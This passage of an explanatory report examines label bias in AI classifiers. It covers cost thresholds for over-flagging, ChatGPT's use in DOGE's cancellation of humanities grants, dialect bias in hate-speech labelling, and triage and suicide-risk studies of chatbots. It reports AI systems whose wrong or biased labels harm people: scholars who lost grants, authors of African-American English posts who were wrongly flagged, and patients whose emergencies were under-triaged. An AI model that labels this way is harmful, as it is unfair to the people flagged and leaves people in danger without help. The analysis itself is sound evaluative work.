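If a miss is only as bad as 5 false alarms, the service would do best to ignore both models. If a miss is as bad as 20, using either model is better than using neither, and B is clearly better than A.

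A's overall precision can mislead a service about this, because it includes the clear cases that B also flags. With a cost ratio of 20, the threshold is about 5%, and 5.8% of A's flags are correct, so A seems to pass the test. But if A flags everything that B does and 200 extra messages, only 4 of the extra messages (2%) are dangerous. That is well below the threshold, so the service should not flag those 200 messages.

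Signal detection theory gives the best position for the threshold directly, if the evidence is equally spread out in both classes:

c = ln( (1 − π) C_FP / (π C_FN) ) / d'

At a prevalence of 2%, A's criterion of −0.38 is the best one if a miss is about 97 times as bad as a false alarm, and B's criterion of +0.38 is the best one if a miss is about 25 times as bad. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the best criterion is about +0.5, slightly stricter than B's, even though B already misses 30% of dangerous messages. A model with that criterion would still flag about 92 of every 1,000 messages when only 20 are dangerous. So a model can give the positive label far more often than the texts warrant and still be too cautious for a service that gives misses more weight than this one does.

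### The argument for flagging when in doubt

Operators who accept an over-flagging model can defend it with a simple argument:

1. Missing a real case costs more than raising a false alarm.
2. A person reviews every flag before anyone acts on it.
3. Each review is cheap.
4. A wrong flag does little harm to the person it concerns.

The model should therefore flag whenever it is in doubt.

To see how much each premise matters, we can add the reviewer to the threshold. Let r be the cost of reviewing one flag and L the harm from a real case that gets no help. The reviewer acts on a share a of the correct flags and on a share q of the wrong ones, and each wrong action does harm h. Flagging is then worthwhile when

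p > (r + qh) / (aL + qh)

This example measures all harms in units of one review, so r = 1, and assumes that an unhelped case is as bad as 20 reviews. If the reviewer never makes a mistake, the threshold is 1/20, or 5%. If the reviewer acts on only 80% of the correct flags and on 10% of the wrong ones, and a wrong action is as harmful as a miss, the threshold rises to 3/18, or about 17%. Even with this fairly good reviewer, the probability required to flag a message is more than three times as high.

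### How much more a miss costs

A missed label often does more harm than an over-assigned one, but the case for over-assigning depends on showing how much more, and the ratio required varies with prevalence. A study of earthquake damage, in which the experimenter deliberately moved a model's threshold, illustrates this.

*FearCaut-Qwen* (Zhou, 2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model that reads images as well as text. The model wrote a description of each building from photographs, then tagged the building Green (inspected), Yellow (restricted use) or Red (unsafe). Of the 65 buildings in the test, 37 should have been tagged Red. The model gave Red to only 10 of those 37, and to none of the other 28 buildings.

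Zhou made the model more likely to assign Red tags without retraining it or changing the prompt. Zhou compared the model's internal values as it processed photographs of frightening scenes and of neutral ones, then added half of the average difference to those values while the model assessed the buildings. Zhou excluded photographs related to disasters or damaged buildings so that the difference would not simply reflect rubble. A random change of the same size and a change derived from happy scenes each had little effect on the number of unsafe buildings caught. Subtracting the difference derived from frightening scenes, instead of adding it, removed every Red tag.

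The table compares this steering with two other conditions. Some of the counts are calculated from Zhou's rates.

| Condition | Unsafe buildings tagged Red, of 37 | Other buildings tagged Red, of 28 | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10 | 0 | 1.52 | +1.35 |
| Fear difference added | 28 | 10 | 1.03 | −0.16 |
| Lower cut-off on the original model's probabilities | 25 | 13 | 0.53 | −0.18 |
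| Original model, given the dataset's own description | 23 | 0 | 2.42 | +0.91 |

Steering raised sensitivity from 27% to 76% by moving the criterion, while d' fell from 1.52 to 1.03. Zhou concludes that the model needed less evidence to label damage but did not get better at recognising it.

The evidence that steering made the model worse at telling the buildings apart is weak. The original model had no false alarms, and d' can't be calculated from a rate of zero, so Zhou used a standard correction that treats the rate as 1.7%. But a true rate of 5% is also compatible with no false alarms in 28 cases, and it would put the original d' at about 1.0, the same as after steering. Lowering the cut-off also reduced the measured d', to 0.53, even though it leaves the buildings in the same order from least to most suspicious. At least part of these falls must therefore come from the way d' is calculated.

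Zhou also argues that steering is better than lowering the cut-off because it gives a higher d' for the same 38 Red tags. Steering produces three more correct Red tags and three fewer wrong ones, which is a small difference on a test of this size.

On this test, steering caught 18 more unsafe buildings and wrongly gave Red tags to 10 more safe ones, so it is worthwhile unless a wrong Red tag is nearly twice as bad as a miss. But 57% of the test buildings were unsafe. In a town where 5% are unsafe, with the same error rates, steering would be worthwhile only if a miss were about 14 times as bad as a wrong tag, and nine in ten Red tags would be wrong. A ratio of 14 to 1 may well be reasonable, since a miss can leave a family sleeping in a building that could collapse. Zhou leaves the choice to engineers, who would have to consider the harm from each kind of error, the share of buildings likely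 to be unsafe and the number that inspectors can check.

The last row of the table is a reason not to settle for a lower threshold. When Zhou replaced the model's own description of each building with the one published in the dataset, the model caught 23 unsafe buildings with no false alarms. Zhou argues that better recognition would not have fixed the problem, since the criterion stayed high. The better descriptions did not lower the criterion, but they still produced most of the gain in sensitivity without adding wrong tags. No operator has such descriptions ready after an earthquake, so the row shows how much a better description could help, not what an existing system can do.

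### When reviewers run out of time

Software security is a good test of the premise that review takes little time, because the purpose of sorting vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could use) is to save time for the people who fix them. Al Haddad, Ikram and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting the Priorities*, asked four models four questions about each of 384 real vulnerabilities, such as whether attackers were already exploiting it and whether they could automate the attack. A fixed decision tree then turned the answers into one of four ratings, from "Track" (keep an eye on it) to "Act" (fix it immediately). The reference ratings came mainly from the US government's cybersecurity agency.

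All four models rated vulnerabilities too high more often than too low. ChatGPT 4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and DeepSeek R1 gave more ratings that were too high than correct ones. Gemini Flash 1.5 did better, with about 22,200 correct ratings and 11,900 that were too high out of some 41,500, but it also had the most that were too low. Whether it was the best model therefore depends on how much worse it is to overlook a serious flaw than to rush to fix a minor one, which the study doesn't estimate.

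Part of this pattern would appear even without a preference for high ratings. Most of the reference ratings were "Track", the lowest, and a model can only get those wrong by rating them too high. The models' ratings also agreed with the reference ratings barely more than by chance (kappa between 0.06 and 0.10). But three of the models used the two most urgent ratings much too often, sometimes more often than the two less urgent ones combined, so label bias is clearly also present. The models were cheap and dated from 2024 and early 2025, and today's may do better. Al Haddad and colleagues also had to invent three organisations, including a power plant, because one of the four questions depends on who owns the software.

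Al Haddad and colleagues argue that needless urgent ratings draw analysts away from the flaws that matter. This is plausible, but they tested models, not analysts, so they did not measure the time analysts lose or the serious flaws they overlook. They also cite an estimate that attackers exploit only 2 to 7% of vulnerabilities. At those rates, treating an average vulnerability as urgent makes sense only if overlooking an exploited one does 13 to 49 times as much harm as rushing to fix an unexploited one.

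A limit on review time changes how the two crisis models compare. Suppose the staff can read 112 flagged messages a day. That is enough to read all of B's flags, so they find the 14 dangerous messages that B caught. A raises 312 flags, and if the staff read 112 of them in no particular order, they will find only 6 or 7 of the 18 dangerous messages it caught. A then leaves more people without help than B does, despite its higher sensitivity. Extra false alarms do little harm while the staff can read every flag, but beyond that point they can keep the staff from reading real cases.

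Sorting the flagged messages by score fixes much of this. Staff who start with the messages that A scores highest do as well as they would with B, because the two models are equally good at telling dangerous messages from harmless ones. Plain "Yes" or "No" labels can't be sorted this way, so an operator who expects a long queue should keep the scores or ask the model for a rating.

Even with enough time, a reviewer who sees mostly false alarms may start to dismiss correct flags too. A catches 4 more dangerous messages than B, but that advantage disappears if reviewers wrongly dismiss 22% of A's correct flags and none of B's. Reviewers may also make the opposite mistake and accept the model's label without much thought. If they accept one wrong flag in ten, A causes 29 mistaken actions and B causes 10.

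There is little direct evidence on how often reviewers do either. The experts in Chintalapati and colleagues' study of clinical trials changed many of the model's answers, so they did not simply defer. But neither that study nor the police study had a comparison group that worked without seeing the model's labels. An operator can measure deference by adding some flags known to be wrong to the queue and counting how many the reviewers reject.

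Review can also be less independent than it looks. In the earthquake study, steering had almost all its effect while the model was describing the photographs, before it chose a tag. An inspector who checked a Red tag against the model's description would be relying on text that the steering had also changed.

### Flags that nobody reviewed

In April 2025, the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, worth over $100 million. The federal judge who ruled on the cancellation, Colleen McMahon, noted that it was the largest in the agency's history (*Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Staff of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body, had used ChatGPT to find grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI).

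DOGE staff asked ChatGPT, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" and told it to begin with "Yes" or "No" and add a brief explanation, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. They did not define DEI for it. One of them testified that he didn't know how the model understood the term, according to International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants*.

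In the case of DOGE's humanities grant cancellations, the only premise of the argument for over-flagging that holds is that review would have taken little effort. The staff acknowledged that they had not looked at any applications when deciding which grants to flag, according to CBS News' *Federal judge finds DOGE's elimination of humanities grants "unlawful"*. One flagged grant was for an anthology of short fiction about the Holocaust by Jewish writers from the Soviet Union. The agency's acting chairman testified that he did not think it was related to DEI, but DOGE cancelled it anyway, International Business Times UK reports. Review can reduce the harm from wrong flags only if the reviewer is able to reject them.

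The wrong flags also did harm. Several of the scholars who sued had grants of $60,000, and two of them say the agency had required them to take leave from their teaching jobs. For the officials, a miss meant that the government kept paying for a project they wanted to cut. A wrong flag took a similar sum from someone whose project they had no reason to cut, and that person could also lose a year's work. If a wrong flag is at least as bad as a miss, the cost rule requires a probability of at least 50% to flag a project.

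Nobody measured how often ChatGPT's answers were wrong, so it is unclear whether the case is an example of label bias. The over-inclusion may come entirely from the question. A project can "relate at all" to DEI through the slightest connection, so "Yes" may be a correct answer for the Holocaust anthology and for a large share of all research in the humanities. Adjusting the model's scores would not have helped, as with the badly worded codebooks that Tai and Li repaired. The officials treated the answer to a very broad question as if it settled the narrow question of whether to cancel the grant. The staff also cut some grants simply to save money, so not every cancellation began with the question about DEI.

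In May 2026, McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the First Amendment and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection, and that DOGE had no legal authority to make them. The government had argued that any sorting of the grants by viewpoint was done by ChatGPT. She rejected this argument and called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument", as quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026).

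None of the three grounds depends on ChatGPT's accuracy. A perfect classifier would have picked out the disfavoured viewpoints more precisely, and DOGE would still have had no authority to cancel the grants. An operator who sets a threshold by weighing missed labels against over-assigned ones assumes that acting on a correct label is legitimate, and has to settle that first.

The ruling may not be final, because the government appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit on 6 July 2026. The case was still open at the end of August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, which also records the appeal.

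### When over-flagging is the safer error

The argument can succeed, for example in a crisis service whose staff read every flagged message in full on the day it arrives. They can reject the flag, and nothing happens to the sender until they have decided. The worst result of a wrong decision is an unnecessary phone call. Here q and h are both small, so the threshold is close to the burden of one review divided by the harm from one miss. If a missed message is as bad as 200 reviews, the service should read any message with more than about a 0.5% chance of being dangerous.

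Even then, flagging every doubtful message goes too far, because almost any message can leave some doubt. The service still has to check that the least suspicious messages it flags, those with the lowest scores, are dangerous often enough to justify reading them. It can do this by counting the real cases among them.

A service should also set a separate threshold for each action it might take, because each action has its own C_FP. Reading a message again takes a minute, calling the sender takes longer, and sending the police to someone's home can do real harm if the message was a joke. An over-flagging model may be fine for choosing which messages to read again but unacceptable for choosing which homes to visit. Much of the apparent disagreement about whether over-flagging is safe may come from people having different actions in mind.

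### Who bears the errors

The cost rule adds C_FP and C_FN as if both errors harmed the same person. That is roughly true for someone who reads their own spam folder. In content moderation, a missed hateful post harms the people it attacks, while a wrong flag harms the author of an acceptable post. A platform can therefore lower the total by shifting harm from one group to the other, and nobody could detect the shift from the total alone.

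The wrong flags may also fall mostly on one group of writers. Okpala and Cheng (2025), in *Large Language Model Annotation Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, had language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, label seven hate speech datasets and then trained classifiers on those labels. They tested the classifiers on tweets in African-American English and Standard American English. The classifiers gave labels such as "hate" and "offensive" to the African-American English tweets more often, and had a higher false positive rate on them. The higher false positive rate matters more, because a difference in the share of flagged tweets could in principle reflect a real difference in content.

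A small group can bear a disproportionate share of the errors without much effect on the average. Suppose a platform has 10,000 acceptable posts, of which 1,000 are in African-American English, and its classifier wrongly flags 10% of those and 5% of the rest. The overall false positive rate is 5.5%, close to the 5% rate for the other posts. But the posts in African-American English receive 100 of the 550 wrong flags, or 18%, though they make up only 10% of the acceptable posts.

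If a classifier's scores are too high for one dialect, a platform that uses the same cut-off for everyone flags posts in that dialect on weaker evidence. A score of 0.3, for example, may mean a 15% chance of hate speech for a post in that dialect and a 30% chance for any other post. Raising the cut-off for all posts would reduce the wrong flags in both groups, but it would leave the inequality in place and miss more real hate speech, some of it aimed at the same people whose posts the classifier wrongly flags.

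Reviewers who see only uncertain cases may miss these errors, because classifiers trained on model labels are often confident when they are wrong, as Hakimi and colleagues found. To find the problem, the platform has to measure the false positive rate separately for each dialect, using reference labels from people who know the dialect well. If the annotators misread the dialect in the same way as the model, the wrong flags will count as correct, and the measured gap between dialects will be too small.

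Naming the dialect in the prompt, an obvious remedy, made the models in Okpala and Cheng's study give the African-American English tweets hateful or offensive labels even more often.

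## Medical triage and suicide-risk labelling

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care. Hospitals use scales of ordered urgency levels, so under-triage here means assigning any level less urgent than the patient needs, and over-triage means assigning any level more urgent. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, found under-triage rates from 2 to 17% and over-triage rates from 8 to 29%. The lowest under-triage rate may partly reflect a stricter definition limited to harm.

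A four-level scale has three thresholds between neighbouring levels, and each can be too low or too high. The same labeller can therefore overestimate urgency at one end of the scale and underestimate it at the other.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a tool that answers the public's health questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, which appeared in Nature Medicine that February. They wrote 60 vignettes (short invented cases) from 30 clinical scenarios, each in one version with test results and one with only symptoms and history. Three doctors set the correct level for each vignette:

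- A: monitor at home
- B: see a doctor in the next few weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

The researchers ran each vignette under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and sex, whether family or friends had played down the symptoms, and whether the patient had trouble getting care. The prompt required a single-letter answer, even if ChatGPT Health would normally have asked a question first.

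Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the other half had two acceptable levels. The table shows the results for the vignettes with one correct level, with counts that were calculated from the percentages in the study's supplementary tables.

| Correct level | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, home | 128 | 45 (35.2%) | | 83 (64.8%) |
| B, weeks | 128 | 119 (93.0%) | 8 | 1 |
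| C, 24 to 48 hours | 160 | 123 (76.9%) | 2 | 35 |
| D, emergency | 64 | 31 (48.4%) | 33 (51.6%) | |

ChatGPT Health was wrong about 65% of the mildest cases and 52% of the emergencies. The paper's abstract is easy to misread on this point because it places the most dangerous failures at the extremes, "nonurgent presentations (35%) and emergency conditions (48%)". The supplement shows that these percentages are accuracies rather than failure rates.

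The 52% under-triage rate is based on only four vignettes, covering two conditions, each with and without test results. ChatGPT Health under-triaged a worsening asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. The responses to each vignette come from 16 versions of the same case, which provide much less evidence than 16 different patients would.

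The rate also depends on which emergencies are included. In additional runs with four textbook emergencies (stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta), ChatGPT Health missed none in 128 responses. With these responses included, it missed 33 of 192, or 17%.

The over-triage of mild cases was found in eight vignettes from four scenarios, such as a sore throat and rectal bleeding in a young adult. ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home in 42 of 64 responses when it had test results but in only 3 of 64 when it didn't, although the correct triage level was the same in both versions. Someone who hasn't been examined has more reason to see a doctor, so part of this over-triage may be sensible caution.

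### Errors towards the middle of a scale

ChatGPT Health rated mild cases as more urgent than they were and severe cases as less urgent. Errors in opposite directions can still be label bias, because label bias concerns how often a model gives each label, not the average urgency of its labels.

Suppose there are 100 patients, 25 at each urgency level from A to D. A labeller wrongly labels 10 A patients as B and 10 D patients as C. The average urgency is still right, but the labeller is biased towards the middle labels, because it has used B and C 35 times each and A and D 15 times each, instead of 25 times each.

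Errors towards the middle don't prove this bias on their own. A patient at the lowest level can only be over-triaged, and one at the highest level can only be under-triaged, so even random errors at the ends move patients towards the middle. But random errors would also move some patients outwards, from B to A and from C to D. To detect a bias, we must compare the number of patients who wrongly leave a label with the number who wrongly receive it.

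ChatGPT Health used the least urgent label, "monitor at home" (A), 53 to 55 times when it was correct for 128 responses, which is a large label bias. It gave 83 of those 128 responses a different label and wrongly labelled only 8 to 10 others A. It used the most urgent label, "emergency" (D), at least 66 times when it was correct for 64 responses. That total was about right, but many of the labels were wrong, because it gave 33 of those 64 responses a different label and labelled 35 responses D that should have been C.

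The total number of emergency labels (D) was correct because of the mix of cases. ChatGPT Health caught 48% of the emergencies and wrongly gave D to about 8% of the other cases. At those rates, missed emergencies and false alarms cancel out when about 14% of cases are emergencies, and 13% of this set were. If half the cases had been emergencies, the same error rates would have produced far too few D labels, and the bias towards the middle would have appeared at both ends of the urgency scale.

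ChatGPT Health recommended some kind of appointment on little evidence (a criterion of about −1.2) but recommended the emergency department only on strong evidence (about +0.7). The middle labels covered the wide range between these two thresholds. Raising or lowering both thresholds together would reduce one error and increase the other, so an operator would have to adjust them separately to reduce both.

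### The same cases in other formats

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) replied in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. They argue that exam-style prompts don't reflect how people use chatbots, and that this format may have caused much of the measured error. They tested other models because ChatGPT Health was not available in their region.

Their first study used 17 scenarios of their own. Five models were right 63.6% of the time with the exam-style prompt and 70.1% of the time when they answered patient-style messages freely. The researchers then took one asthma case and changed only the answer format, running each format 25 times. Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care when it had to choose a letter, but it did in all 25 runs when it answered in its own words. GPT-5.2 went from 4 runs to 25 and Gemini 3 Flash from 6 to 25, while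 two Claude models were right every time in both formats. None of the prompt's other restrictions had an effect of this size. The researchers report no test with the letters swapped, so a preference for particular letters could have contributed.

This result comes from one case, and it did not recur in the original study's asthma vignette without test results. In that vignette, GPT-5.2 chose the emergency letter in all 16 versions, while Claude Opus 4.6 chose it in 7.

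The second study is a much closer replication, in which six models answered all 60 original vignettes, each in its basic version (a white man, with no one playing down the symptoms and no barrier to care). The researchers also had a language model rewrite the vignettes as patients' messages containing the same facts. A doctor checked the rewrites, and the researchers replaced eight that changed the content or the apparent urgency. Two language models converted the free-text answers to levels.

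| What the model received | How it answered | Accuracy, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | Letter, with explanation | 81.8% | 16.7% |
| Original wording without the answer instructions | Free text | 80.6% | 35.4% |
| Patient-style message | Free text | 78.7% | 50.0% |
| Patient-style message | Letter only | 84.4% | 20.8% |

This time, the models did worse in free text. Every free-text answer counted as under-triage was scored C, though many of these recommended care on the same day. For diabetic ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, see someone today, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. The scale has no level for "today", which falls between D (now) and C (24 to 48 hours). The language models scoring the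 answers were told to use the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, so they often chose C. When the six models had to answer the same message with a letter, they chose D in all 12 runs.

A keyword search suggests that 60% of the free-text answers made emergency care depend on something the patient had not yet checked or reported. In a real conversation, the patient could reply and the advice might change. Neither study allowed a second message, so neither measured how often a patient would end up with the wrong advice.

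Fraile Navarro and colleagues also question the reference labels. The doctor who checked the rewrites, a co-author, did not agree that the asthma cases clearly required emergency care, and judged 20 of 23 sampled answers safe. The sample was small, deliberately difficult and read by one person, and the researchers say it doesn't establish the models' safety.

Some of their conclusions go further than their evidence. They write that the same advice scores differently in different formats, but the models wrote a new answer for each format, so the advice itself may have differed, as they acknowledge elsewhere in the paper. They have withdrawn an earlier claim that natural conversation "rescues" triage, and no longer say that format rather than capability drives the failures.

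Part of the original finding still holds. In the asthma vignette with test results, the patient has low oxygen and raised carbon dioxide, a sign that breathing may soon fail. ChatGPT Health chose C in 13 of 16 versions, including the basic one. The six other models chose D in all 12 runs of the same basic prompt, so the format alone can't explain ChatGPT Health's failure on this case. A weaker model might explain it, since the testers' log lists a version of GPT-5 mini, a small model.

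The 15 misses on the asthma vignette without test results are weaker evidence against ChatGPT Health in particular, because the other models also under-triaged that case in 8 of 12 runs. The reply does not dispute the over-triage of mild cases, so that finding also stands, apart from the doubt about cases without test results. But 52% is not a reliable estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general.

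The reply's main claim, that the answer format can change a measured rate threefold, also holds. In its data, the free-text answers to patient-style messages had only a small label bias, with 170 judgments too urgent and 137 not urgent enough. The excess of too-urgent judgments came from vignettes with test results, where 76 were too urgent and 34 not urgent enough. Without test results, the counts were 94 and 103, so the errors went about equally in both directions.

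### Patients in emergency departments

Vignettes leave out much of what makes real patients hard to label. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on records of 39,375 visits to a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. The models assigned each patient a level on the Emergency Severity Index, from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and predicted whether the patient needed admission. The researchers compared these labels with the doctors' decisions at the time.

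| Model | Same level as the doctor | Average leaning towards urgency, in levels | Admission errors lean towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 59.4% | 0.22 | Admitting |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.0% | 0.46 | Neither (similar error rates) |
| Gemini 2.5 | 43.6% | 0.38 | Admitting, slightly |
| GPT-5 Instant | 40.1% | 0.15 | Sending home |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 39.5% | 0.26 | Sending home |
| Qwen 3 | 36.7% | 0.67 | Admitting |
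| Grok 4.0 | 34.2% | 0.74 | Admitting |

On average, all seven models gave more urgent levels than the doctors did. This is evidence of label bias, because errors that cancelled out would leave the average unchanged. Qwen's and Grok's levels were more urgent by an average of about two thirds of a level or more. GPT-5 Instant had the smallest average difference but disagreed with the doctors on 60% of patients, so its main problem was error in both directions.

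The direction of bias also changed with the question. GPT-5 Instant rated patients as slightly too urgent, yet it identified fewer than 25% of the patients whom doctors admitted and correctly ruled out admission for about 85% of the others. These rates give a criterion of at least +0.85. Qwen identified about 79% of admissions and correctly ruled out 57% of the others, for a criterion of about −0.3. A hospital that had measured only the triage levels would have expected GPT-5 Instant to predict too many admissions.

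The doctors could examine their patients, but the models only had short notes that sometimes lacked vital signs. Some of the models' caution may come from this missing information. The study also didn't follow patients after their visit, so it measures disagreement with doctors rather than harm.

*Performance of ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek for non-critical triage support* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2025) tested models on transcripts of 1,057 conversations between triage nurses and patients at three South Korean hospitals. The models had to separate urgent patients (level 3 on the Korean scale) from less urgent ones (levels 4 and 5). The researchers excluded patients at the two most critical levels because asking them for consent could have delayed treatment.

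Nurses had labelled 72% of the patients urgent. The last two columns of the table show how often each model labelled patients urgent, calculated from the published rates. The guided prompt added one example of each level and told the model to avoid under-triage when unsure.

| Model | Sensitivity, basic prompt | Specificity, basic prompt | Labelled urgent, basic prompt | Labelled urgent, guided prompt |
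|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 11.4% | 66.6% | 18% | 47% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 39.2% | 72.3% | 36% | 55% |
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 72.3% | 44% | 46% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 67.9% | 88.9% | 52% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 64.5% | 58.1% | 58% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.3% | 42.9% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.9% | 23.3% | 87% | 77% |

Given the basic prompt and the same patients, five of the seven models used "urgent" too rarely, GPT-4.1 used it about as often as the nurses, and Gemini 2.5 Pro used it too often. These differences are large enough to show label bias. In a check of 50 cases, senior doctors disagreed with the nurses on four and rated all four patients as more urgent, so the true share of urgent patients was, if anything, above 72%.

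GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used the label "urgent" less often when instructed to avoid under-triage. One possible reason is that two of the three examples in the guided prompt were not urgent, and models can copy the majority label in their examples. The study changed the examples and the instruction together, so it can't separate their effects.

Lee and colleagues report that the guided prompt improved every model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have become worse at telling the patients apart. Its accuracy barely changed, from 73.8% to 73.5%, but its sensitivity rose to 89.2% while its specificity fell to 33.1%. These rates imply that d' fell from about 1.7 to 0.8.

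With the basic prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled 11% of urgent patients and 33% of less urgent patients as urgent, so its d' was negative. It may have applied the scale backwards in some cases. The guided prompt raised its d' to about 0.9.

Some errors came from missing evidence. The three best models all under-triaged 36 patients, 12 of whom had come from another clinic or hospital for reasons the conversation didn't mention. They also all over-triaged 26 patients, half of whom had minor injuries and had mentioned pain or bleeding.

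### When most test cases are urgent

In the Korean study, a program that labelled every patient urgent would have an accuracy of 72.0%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its F1 would be 0.84, higher than that of any model in the table with either prompt. Because so many of the cases are urgent, a model can score well on both measures by over-triaging.

Cai, Bi and colleagues (2026) discuss the same problem in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology*. They gave six recent models 50 vignettes, of which 25 required immediate emergency care and 25 called for a routine appointment or observation at home. They point out that a program that always answered "emergency" would be right half the time and miss no emergencies. It would match the sensitivity of the four models that caught every emergency.

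The six models did not behave like this program. At worst, a model wrongly recommended emergency care in 3 of 75 answers. The models had more trouble choosing between a routine appointment and home observation. The table gives the number of wrong answers out of 150.

| Model | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8-MAX | 5 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 7 |
| Kimi 3.0 | 9 | 8 |
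| Ant Afu | 4 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13 | 16 |

Ant Afu, a health assistant, overestimated urgency more often than it underestimated it, although the counts are small. The first four models made roughly equal numbers of errors in each direction and show little sign of label bias.

Claude leaned towards the middle label, although its errors also look balanced. Its published error rates imply that it recommended a routine appointment 50 to 55 times, although only 42 answers should have recommended one. Most of the extra recommendations were for patients who could have stayed at home. This estimate rests on only 11 home-observation vignettes, each run three times, so different vignettes might give a different result.

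Current models can also lean towards less urgent advice. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three models on questions about breathing problems, with 150 answers from each. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 7 and over-triaged 8, with no clear leaning. Grok 4.1 under-triaged 20 and over-triaged 11, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 15% of the time, so this is only weak evidence of label bias.

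### Suicide risk

ChatGPT Health can show a crisis message that directs people to a suicide helpline. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with seven scenarios in which the patient had suicidal thoughts, and the message appeared in 41 of 224 responses. In one scenario, where the patient had identified a method, it appeared in all 16 responses when the scenario included no test results and in none of the 16 when it included them.

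In Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), the study's senior author, Girish Nadkarni, calls the alerts "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts only weakly support this. The alert appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had identified a method and in 25 of 128 (20%) when they had not, and 23 of those 25 came from a single scenario. The results do show that the alerts were highly inconsistent. If all seven scenarios called for an alert, ChatGPT Health was also strongly biased against giving one, but the tables don't show when one should have appeared.

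Patil, Tao and Gedhu (2025) tested finer distinctions in *Evaluating LLM Reasoning for Suicide Screening with the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale*. The Columbia scale is a set of screening questions of increasing severity. Five models rated about 1,200 short Reddit posts from 0 (no suicidal thoughts) to 6 (a suicide attempt or preparations for one). Trained assessors had already rated the same posts. The models, which are now old, matched the assessors' ratings exactly on 60% (Gemini 1.5 Pro) to 73% (Claude 3 Sonnet) of posts, and most errors were between neighbouring levels.

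An error of one level can still determine whether someone gets help. On the screening form, a person is high risk from level 4, when they have some intention of acting on their thoughts. Claude and GPT often confused levels 3 and 4. Patil and colleagues also report a measure of agreement that gives credit for near misses. Every model scored above 0.83 on it, but it doesn't distinguish an error between levels 3 and 4 from a harmless one between levels 1 and 2.

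Mistral and Gemini often rated posts at level 0 as showing early suicidal thoughts. This may be label bias, but models can only misrate a level 0 post upwards. The paper's text doesn't report how many posts the models wrongly rated 0, or how many errors went in each direction overall, so these results don't establish label bias.

Some of the error may come from the prompt. The form treats a past attempt as high risk only if it happened in the last three months, but the prompt assigned level 6 to any attempt, however old. One post described an attempt from the previous year and a continuing wish to die. Three models rated it 6, LLaMA rated it 5, and Gemini rated it 4 on the grounds that the post showed no current preparation. Gemini's rating was wrong under the prompt's rule, but the form's time limit partly supports its reasoning about the past attempt.

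It is also unclear whether newer systems lean towards more or less urgent advice on questions about depression. *Large language models for late-life depression* collected 90 answers from each of three models. ChatGPT under-triaged in 9 answers and over-triaged in 7, compared with 14 and 8 for Gemini and 20 and 10 for Doubao. All three lean towards less urgent advice, but only Doubao's imbalance is large enough to suggest label bias, and even that could be due to chance.

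A model can also label how a chatbot responds to someone at risk. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, a validation study of VERA-MH, an automated safety test. They simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users with different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians and GPT-4o rated five aspects of the chatbot's behaviour in each conversation, such as whether it asked about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help. The most serious rating was "High Potential for Harm".

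Comparing GPT-4o with each clinician gives 1,350 pairs of ratings. GPT-4o missed a rating of high potential for harm in 61 pairs and wrongly gave one in 53. Chance could easily produce a difference that small, so the study shows errors but no clear label bias overall. The errors still matter, because the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as raters caught only 77 to 85% of the behaviour that a majority of clinicians rated harmful.

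GPT-4o's too-severe and too-lenient ratings were about even in total, but it may lean one way on particular aspects. Compared with the clinicians' majority, it was harsher on guiding users to human help (about 10 ratings too severe and 4 too lenient) and more lenient on asking about suicidal thoughts (about 5 too severe and 8 too lenient). These counts are too small to establish a bias on either aspect. If the leanings are real, a developer who relied on GPT-4o's ratings would put too much effort into how the chatbot refers people to help and too little into whether it asks if they are suicidal.

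## Models that judge the output of other models

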